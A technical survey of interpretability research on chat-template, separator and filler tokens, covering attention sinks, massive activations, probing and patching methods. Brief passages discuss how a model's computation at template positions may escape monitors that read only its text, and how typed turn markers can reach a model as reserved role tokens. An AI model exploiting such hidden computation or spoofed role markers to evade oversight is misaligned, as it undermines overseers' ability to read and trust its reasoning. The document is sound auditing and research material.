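# Computation at chat template, separator and filler tokens in language models

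## Structural tokens in a chat and how a model can compute at them

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and writes by predicting one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Meta's open Llama 3 models, released in 2024, have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Most tokens in a conversation carry its content. The rest, called structural tokens, mark where a message begins and ends, whose message it is, and where one sentence or paragraph ends and the next begins. Researchers have also given models tokens with no content, either filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, or pause tokens, which a model learns to use during training.

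Today's chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that runs the same layers at a full stop or a turn marker as at the word "France". A turn marker looks identical in every conversation, but the numbers the model computes at it differ between conversations and don't appear in the transcript. These numbers may hold important information or very little, and researchers have studied them with methods that vary widely in strength.

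### From tokens to a prediction

The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, that list has 4,096 entries and the model revises it in 32 layers, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The running vector at one token position is the residual stream of that position. Each layer adds to it and leaves the old contents in the sum. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write what layer *l* does at position *i* in two steps:

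$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The first step, attention, draws on the token's own position and earlier ones. The second step, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that works only on the vector at its own position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains this difference. Information can therefore move from one token to another only through attention.

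Each layer has several attention heads, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter model. A head computes a query vector *q* at the current position, and a key *k* and a value *v* at every position it may read. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad j \le i$$

where *d* is the length of the key. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the result into the residual stream at *i*. The weights always sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant, and some tokens, known as attention sinks, collect a large share while contributing little content.

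The condition *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Later tokens cannot change the computation at earlier positions, so the serving software stores the earlier keys and values in a KV cache and runs the layers only for each new token as the model generates its reply.

At each layer, the cache holds fewer numbers per token than the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value has 128 numbers. Each token therefore has 1,024 numbers of keys and 1,024 of values per layer, or 65,536 numbers across all 32 layers. A later token can get information from an earlier position only through these numbers. At any one layer, part of the 4,096-number residual stream is therefore unavailable to every later position, even if a researcher with direct access could easily read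 it.

### The chat template

A chat is still a single sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains in its documentation page *Chat templates*. An application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. The chat template turns this list into one sequence by wrapping each message in tokens, called role delimiters, that name the speaker and close the turn. In open models, the template is usually a short piece of code stored with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains an example template line by line.

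Templates vary a good deal. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but mark turns differently, and Hugging Face warns that such models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. The sequence normally ends with an assistant turn that has been opened but left empty. If the application omits this, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Delimiters get their function from training. Developers format every example conversation with the template and, as Lambert describes, usually mask the prompt so that the loss is computed only on the response tokens. The template tokens between the user's message and the response are part of the prompt, so at most of them the loss doesn't include the model's next-token prediction during this stage. Training affects the computation at those positions only through what later positions read from them. Those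 positions could therefore hold whatever helps the response, though a given model may not use them this way.

Typing a marker's characters into a message box does not always produce the marker. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the twelve characters that open a turn can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary tokens, depending on the tokenizer's settings on the server. The reserved token has its own learned vector and appeared at every genuine turn boundary in the model's later training. Both versions decode to the same text, so anyone auditing structural tokens has to check the token IDs to tell which version the model received.

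### A question of ten tokens

The question "Which river runs through the capital city of France?" has nine words and a question mark, which make ten tokens in Llama 3. It also has an unstated intermediate step, which is to identify the capital as Paris before naming the Seine. In the Llama 3 format, documented in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, five tokens come between the question and the model's reply. These tokens make up the template region, and Arditi and colleagues call them the post-instruction tokens.

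| Position | Token | What attention there can read |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Start of text, header-opening marker, the word "user", header-closing marker, double line break | Only these opening tokens, nothing of the question |
| 1–10 | The question | The opening tokens and the question up to that point |
| 11 | End-of-turn marker | The whole question |
| 12 | Header-opening marker | The whole question and position 11 |
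| 13 | The word "assistant" | The whole question and positions 11–12 |
| 14 | Header-closing marker | The whole question and positions 11–13 |
| 15 | Double line break | The whole question and positions 11–14 |

The header-opening marker appears twice, and both copies start from the same vector. After the first layer, their vectors can differ. The copy at position 12 can attend to "France", but the copy before the question ends up with the same vector whatever the user asks. In a longer chat, the header of the user's second message can attend to the first exchange but not to the message it introduces.

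After the full question has come in, each of the 32 layers updates the state at five positions, which gives 160 updates. Of these, 156 could affect the response. The other four are the last layer's updates at positions 11 to 14, which have no effect because no later layer uses them and the template has already fixed the next token.

They also do not form a chain of 156 steps, because what layer 12 writes at position 11 becomes available to position 12 only at layer 13. The longest sequence of dependent layers between the question and the first word of the reply is therefore 32, with or without the extra tokens. The template region adds room for parallel work but no depth. Depth grows when the model writes a token and receives it as input, since another 32 layers then run on top of the earlier result. This happens in a chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they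 answer.

The figure of 160 counts opportunities for computation, which a model may not use. The model predicts the first word of the reply at position 15, where attention can read the question directly, so it could in principle make no use of positions 11 to 14. Real models do seem to use the template positions. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that safety-related decisions in various chat models rely heavily on information gathered in the template region.

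### The kinds of structural token

An audit starts with a list of the structural tokens, and the tokenizer's list of special tokens leaves some of them out. Of the five tokens after the example question, three are reserved markers and two come from the ordinary vocabulary. "Assistant" is a word that anyone may type, and the double line break at position 15 is the same vocabulary entry as a paragraph break in an essay. A search restricted to special tokens would therefore miss position 15, where the model starts its reply.

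Meta's *Llama 3.1* page, which covers a later version of the format, describes most kinds of special token. A start-of-text token comes first, so it can attend only to itself. Next come role delimiters, two markers that surround a role name. The roles are system, user, assistant and a fourth for the output of tools such as a search engine. An end-of-turn marker closes a finished reply, while an end-of-message marker means that the model has paused so that outside software can run a tool and return the result. Another tag opens a tool call. The application writes the headers, but the model generates the tool tag at the start of its own messages and the stop markers at the end, so the training loss includes those tokens.

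Reasoning models add a pair of markers around the chain of thought. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains that when a developer switches reasoning off in Qwen3, the template inserts an empty reasoning block, which puts an opening marker, a closing marker and some line breaks between the assistant header and the answer. This lengthens the template region, and every token in it can attend to the question. The same template deletes reasoning from earlier rounds once the user sends a new message, so later replies are generated without that text or its keys and values.

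Separator tokens such as full stops, commas and line breaks are by far the most common kind of structural token, and they appear in everyone's messages. A separator at the end of a sentence can attend to the whole sentence, just as position 11 can attend to the whole question.

### Three ways to examine a position

Researchers mostly use linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching to find out what information a position holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, covers the strengths and weaknesses of each method.

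A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the residual stream *h* at one position and layer. Training fits weights *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wh* + *b* gives the right label. To test whether position 12 holds the country in the example, a researcher would run many questions about different countries, save the vector at position 12 each time, train the probe on some of the vectors and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the country, or at least something closely correlated with it, is decodable there. For example, the probe may be relying on a word that appears more often in questions about Egypt. A flexible probe can also score well by memorising. The standard check for this is a control task, in which the researcher assigns the labels at random, trains the probe again and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. Low accuracy doesn't show that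 the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up. Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that any later layer uses the information, and Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing.

The logit lens needs no training. At the end of its last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix halfway up:

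$$\mathrm{logits}_l = W_U\, h_l$$

If "Paris" ranked near the top at position 15 in a middle layer and "Seine" did in the final layer, that would suggest the model had gone through the intermediate step. But the middle layers may store information in a format that the output matrix does not fit, so seemingly unrelated tokens don't prove that a position holds no information. Template tokens are also hard to interpret because the lens shows which next token the vector favours, and at positions 11 to 14 the next token is a fixed piece of template. Information that the model keeps there for use a few positions later need not resemble a next-token prediction.

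Two related methods are meant to fix this. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but this pulls its readings towards the model's final prediction. The newer Jacobian lens estimates how changing the vector at one position would alter the final layer at that position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. This is more useful for studying template tokens because it includes their effects on later positions. It still decodes single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write may come out garbled.

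Activation patching differs from both because it changes the computation. It takes two runs, say the France question and the same question with "Egypt" in its place, which has the same length. The researcher copies the residual stream at one position and layer from the Egypt run into the France run, lets the remaining layers proceed, and measures a score *M*, such as how much more strongly the model favours "Seine" than "Nile". The effect is

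$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

If patching position 13 swings the answer towards the Nile, the vector there carried something that the model used.

A null result is weaker. Position 15 can go straight to the question, and neighbouring tokens may hold copies, so patching one position at a time can make each of the five look dispensable when together they are not. Patching them as a group is an obvious next step. A positive result has limits too, because a whole vector brings along everything that differs between the two runs. It may have carried the country, the capital or the river, and the swing in the answer would look much the same. Researchers can narrow this down by patching only the part of the vector that lies along a probe's direction *w*. They can also delete that part, replacing *h* with

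$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and see whether behaviour changes, a technique known as amnesic probing. Deletion is seldom clean. It may leave some of the property behind or damage something else, and both spoil the inference.

### Four findings to keep apart

Papers on structural tokens report four kinds of result, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

| Finding | What establishes it | What stays open |
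|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to the token | The attention weights, measured over many texts | Whether the token passes on anything that matters |
| Information is decodable there | A linear probe with a control task, or a lens | Whether the model uses it |
| The model uses the information | Activation patching, or removal of a probed direction | Whether other positions carry it as well |
| The text shows no trace of it | A serious attempt to recover it from the text alone | Whether a better reader would succeed |

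Attention weights are the easiest of these to collect and to overinterpret. A head writes the weighted sum of the values, so a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance. It is just as unsafe to infer that a model uses information because a probe can decode it. One reason is that the probe has the full vector, whereas later positions get only its keys and values through the KV cache.

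The last finding is the one that matters to people who monitor models by reading their output, and none of the three methods can establish it. It is trivially true of the template tokens, whose text never changes and so cannot reveal anything, so the relevant text is the response. Suppose the model answers the example question with "The Seine". The reply does not mention Paris, and patching might well show that the model used a representation of Paris on the way, but any reader can fill in the missing step. A monitor has a problem only when a causal test shows that the model used some information, and people or other models try hard to infer it from the text and fail. Their failure may reflect their own limits as well as what the text leaves out.

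## Telling attention sinks from tokens that carry content

Ranking the positions in a chat by the attention they receive usually puts an attention sink at the top, often the first token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model whose first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. A start-of-text token can't hold any information about the conversation, because the causal mask stops it from attending to later tokens. But sinks also form at full stops and line breaks, which can attend to the text before them, and attention weights alone don't show whether these tokens pass on any information.

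### A head that does nothing

A head's attention weights sum to one at every position, but many heads perform their function only occasionally. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two cases from earlier studies. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A head in Llama 2 7B spreads its attention widely over code but puts nearly all of it on the first token in ordinary prose.

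Take the earlier question, "Which river runs through the capital city of France?", and imagine an attention head that copies the name of a country to the question mark. At the word "runs", no country has appeared yet, so the head has nothing to copy. Suppose the head can attend only to the start-of-text token and the first three words (ignoring the other template tokens), and that each value vector has only two numbers.

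| Token | Score before softmax | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 6 | 0.9926 | (0.02, −0.01) |
| "Which" | 0 | 0.0025 | (1, 0) |
| "river" | 0 | 0.0025 | (0, 2) |
| "runs" | 0 | 0.0025 | (−1, 1) |

The weighted sum is about (0.020, −0.003), so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without the start token, the three words would share the weight equally and the output would be (0, 1), a meaningless blend fifty times as long. At the question mark, the same head has a relevant token to read. If "France" scores 10 there, while the start token still scores 6 and the other nine tokens score 0, "France" gets 98% of the weight. The sink therefore acts as a threshold that a token's score has to exceed before the head reads mainly from that token.

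All this depends on the sink's small value. Change the start token's value to (3, 1) and the attention weights stay exactly the same, but the head now adds about (2.98, 1.00) at "runs", and nearly the same vector wherever else it finds no country. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn the connection into a bound. If a sink takes at least 1 − *ε* of the weight and the head's output is no longer than *δ*, the sink's value *v*<sub>s</sub> must satisfy

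$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest value in view. In the first version of the example the bound is 0.035 and the actual length is 0.022. The bound needs both conditions, since a dominant sink with a long value is perfectly possible.

### How researchers came across sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to make models process endless conversations by keeping only the most recent keys and values in the KV cache. With only the latest 1,024 tokens cached, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly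 mattered. Models differ in how much they depend on the first tokens. Dropping them raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

Xiao and colleagues reasoned that training easily turns the first tokens into sinks because every later position can see them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, then found that a few very large activations distinguish such tokens inside the model. In Llama 2 7B, two coordinates of the residual stream reach magnitudes of roughly 2,600 and 1,500, while the median is about 0.2. These activations occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them. In Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B, they also occur at commas and at words such as "and" and "of".

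The same full stop can be a sink in one prompt and not in another. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its massive activation at the first full stop when the text has no start token. With a start token in front, the massive activation moves to that token. An auditor who studies separators on bare text may therefore get results that don't hold inside the chat template.

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B raised perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts had almost no effect, nor did zeroing the same number of ordinary values. The model needs these values, but they hold almost no information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*.

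Something similar happens in vision transformers, which treat each patch of an image as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found abnormally large vectors at patches of plain background and argued that the models were reusing those patches for internal computation. They trained models with a few extra tokens, called register tokens, which the models used for this computation instead, and the large vectors no longer appeared at the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining, by finding the neurons that create the large vectors and editing their activations.

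Sun, Chen and colleagues doubted that registers gather information about the image. They replaced every register's state, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, and the largest model's accuracy on ImageNet classification stayed at 87.0%. The accuracy of three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 points. This is good evidence that image classification doesn't rely on what registers hold about a particular image. The evidence is weaker for tasks that label each part of an image, where Darcet and colleagues reported some of their gains.

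### Why massive activations and sinks occur together

The most complete explanation of massive activations so far is in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), which traces them through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream. The values stay there because later blocks only add to the stream, until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st.

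The block that creates them is an MLP. For the few affected coordinates *k*, it behaves approximately like

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where *λ*<sub>k</sub> is very large and *s* is a direction that all these coordinates share. A token whose vector *h* points along *s* gets enormous values in all of them at once, while most tokens have almost no component along *s* and get nothing unusual.

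The first token lines up with *s* because it can attend only to itself. All its attention weights are one, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and training can shape that map to point the result along *s*. The choice of token makes little difference, as 127,956 of the 128,256 vocabulary items in Llama 3 8B produce massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks line up with *s* for a different reason. Their learned vectors are unusually large after the early normalisation steps, which makes several heads at that position attend mostly to the position itself and leaves the token nearly as isolated as the first one. An auditor can therefore infer that a separator with a massive activation took in little information from its sentence through those early heads.

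Normalisation then turns the massive activations into a sink. Before each attention block, Llama-style models rescale the vector with RMSNorm, which, apart from some learned scaling factors, is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

With the average values for Llama 2 7B, the length of *h* is about 2,970 and √*d* is 64. Normalisation reduces the two huge coordinates to about 55 and −32, and a coordinate of 0.2 to 0.004. At an ordinary token, the normalised coordinates have a root mean square of 1. The attention heads in these layers therefore receive almost none of any other information a sink token holds, even though a probe on the raw residual stream might still find it. The same large values can also disrupt probe training.

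After this step, all tokens with massive activations look nearly identical, so they have nearly the same key within any one head. In some heads, most tokens' queries lie closer to that key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and those heads have a sink. Other heads lack this alignment and attend according to content. Qwen3-4B has no start token, so its first token is whatever the input begins with. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the seventh layer, this token's state still points in nearly the same direction for every input and hardly changes from layer to layer.

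Massive activations and attention sinks usually appear at the same tokens, but each can occur without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio measures how widespread strong sinks are.

| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
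| Normalise each block's output, and its input only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Shrink each head from 128 dimensions to 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |

The second and third rows have sinks without massive activations. In the fourth row, the largest activation is ten times the baseline, but sinks are much rarer. A massive activation therefore doesn't prove that a token is a sink, nor does its absence prove that the token carries content. The fourth row also suggests that sinks help heads ignore distant material. Heads learn to use the first token this way when the training loss includes positions near the start of a text. Most of the pressure to do so seems to disappear when the loss covers only positions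 with a long preceding context.

The mechanism behind attention sinks differs between architectures. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied an older model that adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Erasing the first token's own vector barely changed the share of attention its position received, from 56.3% to 56.1%, but replacing its position vector with the second position's cut that share to 1.7%. The sink also relied on learned biases in the queries. Many newer models with strong sinks lack these biases, so they must produce their sinks in some other way.

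### When a sink is necessary

Training habits alone might explain sinks, in which case a better optimiser could avoid them. Ran-Milo proved that for one kind of task it could not. Each sequence starts with an empty token, and one later position *j* carries a trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens seen so far, leaving out the empty one, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else:

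$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & i = j\\[2ex] 0 & i \ne j \end{cases}$$

The theorem for a single softmax attention layer is that if the model's worst-case error is small enough, then with high probability every position without the trigger puts nearly all its weight on the first token. The proof is by contradiction. If a noticeable share went to ordinary tokens instead, the model would have to shrink those tokens' values to almost nothing to keep its output close to zero. Their content is random and continuous, so some of the shrunken tokens differ clearly from one another. When such a token comes before a trigger, the correct average depends on the difference that the model has erased. The model would then make a large error at the trigger, which contradicts the assumption that its worst-case error is small.

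The theorem's assumptions limit where it applies. The model consists only of attention layers, with no MLPs, and each input comes with coordinates that mark the first token, the trigger and all other tokens. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more non-trigger positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head put almost no attention on the first token while others had strong sinks. The result also depends on softmax. Ran-Milo constructs a layer with ReLU attention that solves the task perfectly with no sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one.

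The theorem doesn't cover language modelling, but a small experiment by Rizwan and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They trained models of about a million parameters to find an item in a list. The first token took 31.6% of attention when the loss covered every position, and 4.9% when it covered only the answer. The models found the item about equally often in both cases. The sink seems to come from positions that must produce an output but have little to read.

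### Gates and learned sinks

Designers can give a head another way to do nothing. Gated attention multiplies the head's output *o*<sub>i</sub> by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's state *x*<sub>i</sub>:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i$$

A gated attention head can close its gate when it has nothing to add. Rizwan and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, adding gates cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A single gate shared by all heads also shrank the activations but left the first token with 30.1% of attention. The gate also has to respond to the context. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a gate computed from the current state cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% without raising perplexity, while a fixed gate left it at 42.2%.

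A model may have gates but make little use of them. In the small models of Rizwan and colleagues, the gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model, and the drop in sinks was well within the variation between training runs. Some large deployed models also have gates, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. An auditor should check for them before interpreting attention weights, because even a heavily attended token with a long value vector may contribute nothing if the gate is closed.

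A learned sink keeps the idle option inside the softmax but stops using the text for it. Xiao and colleagues put one trainable token at the start of every training example, and their models then needed only that token to stay stable with a short cache. Sun, Chen and colleagues instead gave each head an extra key and value that belong to no token, and massive activations disappeared from a small GPT-2 model. A simpler option adds 1 to the denominator:

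$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(z_{im})}$$

where *z*<sub>ij</sub> is the score before softmax. In the worked example, a head could drop the start token, lower the three words' scores from 0 to −6 and get exactly the same tiny weights on them. In practice this worked less well for Xiao and colleagues. Their model with the extra 1 still needed several of the first tokens in its cache, possibly because the extra term can supply only a value of zero and the model also wanted a constant that wasn't zero.

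### Idle position or shared message

The accounts so far treat a sink as a place to put unneeded attention. Darcet and colleagues proposed a more useful role in image models, as a place where the network gathers global information and retrieves it later. If language models did this at separators, some sinks would carry the content an auditor is looking for.

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) suggests that attention sinks in language models tag tokens, and that deeper layers use the tags to tell segments of text apart. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, some tokens attended to one sink and the rest to another. Tokens that attended to the same sink received a similar addition to their states, which the paper calls a tag, and the same grouping was still visible 14 layers later. The paper also shows how a two-layer model can use a separator to average only the numbers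 that come after it. In the first layer, every later number attends to the separator, which adds a large value to one coordinate of that number's state. The second layer then averages the numbers that have this large value.

The construction shows that this mechanism can work, but not that a trained model needs it, although the paper's abstract says that averaging makes it necessary. The grouping in Phi-3 shows only that the information is decodable. To test whether the model uses it, Zhang and colleagues compressed the model in ways that kept or destroyed the sinks. The versions that lost sinks gained less from worked examples in the prompt, but compression changes much else in a model, so losing the sinks may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues accept that sinks at the first token may be idle and limit their claim to later ones.

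In this construction, the separator's value is the same in every sequence, so it holds no information about the numbers. But only later tokens receive the tag it passes on, and the next layer uses that tag to select which numbers to average. A token can therefore be useful even though its own state never changes, because the information lies in which tokens receive the tag.

Fesser and colleagues tested the two readings directly, but only in vision transformers. In DINOv2-G, a large image model, they found two groups of sinks. Most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, as expected if those positions are idle. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every patch that attended to them. Setting the value vectors to zero barely changed the final output for the first group but changed it substantially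 for the second.

Some sinks do affect the rest of the network, but their effect is much the same for every image. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the value of such a sink with the corresponding value from a different image, the output changed far less than when they inserted an ordinary token's value. These sinks therefore act more like the constant bias described by Sun, Chen and colleagues than like stored information about the image. The result leaves open whether separators in language models behave the same way, since separators receive information only from earlier text and their content varies more than that of a patch of sky.

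Removing one kind of sink can lead to more of the other. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, idle sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, and sinks with a shared message rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If language models respond in the same way, the sinks that remain in a gated model are more worth examining than those in an ungated one.

### Tests for an idle position

An auditor can start by checking whether the token's state varies with the input. To do this, they can run a few hundred different conversations, save the keys and values at the token's position, and compare how much they vary with how much they vary at ordinary words. The raw residual stream is less suitable, because a massive activation can make two states look identical even when they differ in other dimensions. The position must come after the text that changes, which excludes the start token and the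 header before the user's message. If the keys and values vary, the token may carry content or just a by-product of it. If they don't, it carries no content from the conversation, but it may still act as a constant or a tag.

The next step is to measure the length of the token's value vector in each head, after the output matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and compare it with the average for other tokens in the same head. A short value on a heavily attended token suggests an idle position. The one-fifth threshold from DINOv2-G is a reasonable starting point, though it comes from an image model and may not suit a language model. A long value means the position is not idle for that head, unless a gate suppresses it.

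Ablation then shows whether the contribution matters. It must replace only the value and leave the key alone, so that the attention weights in that layer stay the same. The first two columns of results below follow the pattern Fesser and colleagues found, and the third shows what activation patching should give if the token carries content.

| Intervention on the value | Idle position | Constant contribution | Content from this conversation |
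|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | Little change | Output changes | Output changes |
| Replace it with the average over many conversations | Little change | Little change | Output changes |
| Replace it with the value from another conversation | Little change | Little change | Output moves towards that conversation's |
| Replace it with an ordinary token's value | Output changes | Output changes | Output changes |

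Deleting a token, or blocking attention to it, is a poor test of whether it carries content. The attention it received goes to other tokens, and the model can fail badly even if the token held no content, so the damage shows only that the model needs a sink. The model failed this way when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first four tokens from the cache. Zeroing massive activations carries the same risk because it changes the keys as well as the values.

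As with patching single positions, changing one head at a time can give a misleading null result, because other heads may carry the same content. A score that measures only the next word will also miss effects on later sentences. A finding that a token is a sink or carries content applies only to the head and layer tested, since a full stop can be idle in some heads and pass on content in others. Filler tokens need the same checks before anyone concludes that the model uses them for computation.

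## Checking what is stored at punctuation and other separators

A full stop can attend to every word before it. A model could therefore gather the content of a sentence at the full stop, and later positions could attend to that one token instead of to each word. Experiments on several models suggest that this happens, but models differ widely in how much they depend on it, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

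### How a comma can stand in for a clause

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) traces one case in the open model Pythia-2.8b. In a typical test story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the text stops after "John feels very". The score is the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous". The right word depends on John's attitude, which appears only at the start of the story.

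Part of that information reaches the final token in stages. Attention at the comma after "John hates parties" copies the attitude from the clause into the comma's residual stream. In later layers, heads at the second "John" and at "feels" attend mainly to this comma and less to the words of the clause. Heads at the final token, where the model makes its prediction, then read from "John" and "feels". Since the heads at "John" and "feels" attend to John's comma rather than Mark's, the keys at the two commas must differ in a way that the heads can match to the name.

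The comma still stood out when Tigges and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, which filters out idle attention sinks. The model uses both the information stored at the comma and information taken directly from the words. Models can also store information at ordinary words. In GPT-2 Small, nine heads handled a simpler task with short film reviews, and some of them stored the sentiment at the second occurrence of the word "movie".

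### Why deleting punctuation proves little

To measure how much of the preceding text a single token holds, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined the token's states from all layers into one vector *e*<sub>i</sub>. They then trained a copy of the model to write out the preceding tokens *w* from that vector alone. The score is the copy's loss,

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

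so a low score means that the copy recovers more of the text. On Wikipedia passages, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores in OPT, Phi and Llama models, and nouns had some of the highest. This finding concerns only what is decodable.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted tokens from the input and measured accuracy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, removing all punctuation lowered the accuracy of four models by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on BABILong-4k, which scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of text from books. In one version of the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o deleted only the punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "and") that it classified as removable without changing the meaning.

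| BABILong-4k accuracy | Original text | No punctuation | No punctuation or stop words | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0% | 37.7% | 32.2% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 35.9% | 30.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 30.8% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as a sign that models store important context at these tokens. But deleting a comma also removes a boundary between clauses and leaves text unlike most of the model's training data. GPT-4o's judgement helps with changes of meaning but doesn't make the text less unusual. For Mistral and Qwen, its selective deletions did at least as much damage as removing every stop word and punctuation mark. If the damage came mainly from lost storage, deleting fewer tokens should have done less damage.

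The reconstruction test has the opposite weakness. It doesn't change the text, but a separator may hold information that later positions don't use. A convincing experiment must keep the words and punctuation unchanged and alter only what later positions receive from the separator.

### Changing the comma and leaving the text alone

Tigges and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of stories in which the characters' attitudes were reversed. They swapped value vectors between the stories at the commas, at the phrases before them, or at both. They also froze the attention weights, so patching could not change how much the heads attended to each position. Patching only the commas reduced the logit difference by 37%. Patching the phrases while keeping the original commas reduced it by 38%, and patching both reduced it by 75%. In these stories, the two commas therefore contributed about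 as much as the phrases they followed.

Tigges and colleagues ended each phrase with a full stop and inserted irrelevant text after it. The ratio of the effect of patching the full stops to the effect of patching the phrases rose as this text got longer, from 0.29 with no extra tokens to 0.63 with 10, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The ratio could have risen because patching the phrases had less effect, so this doesn't show that the effect of patching the full stops grew.

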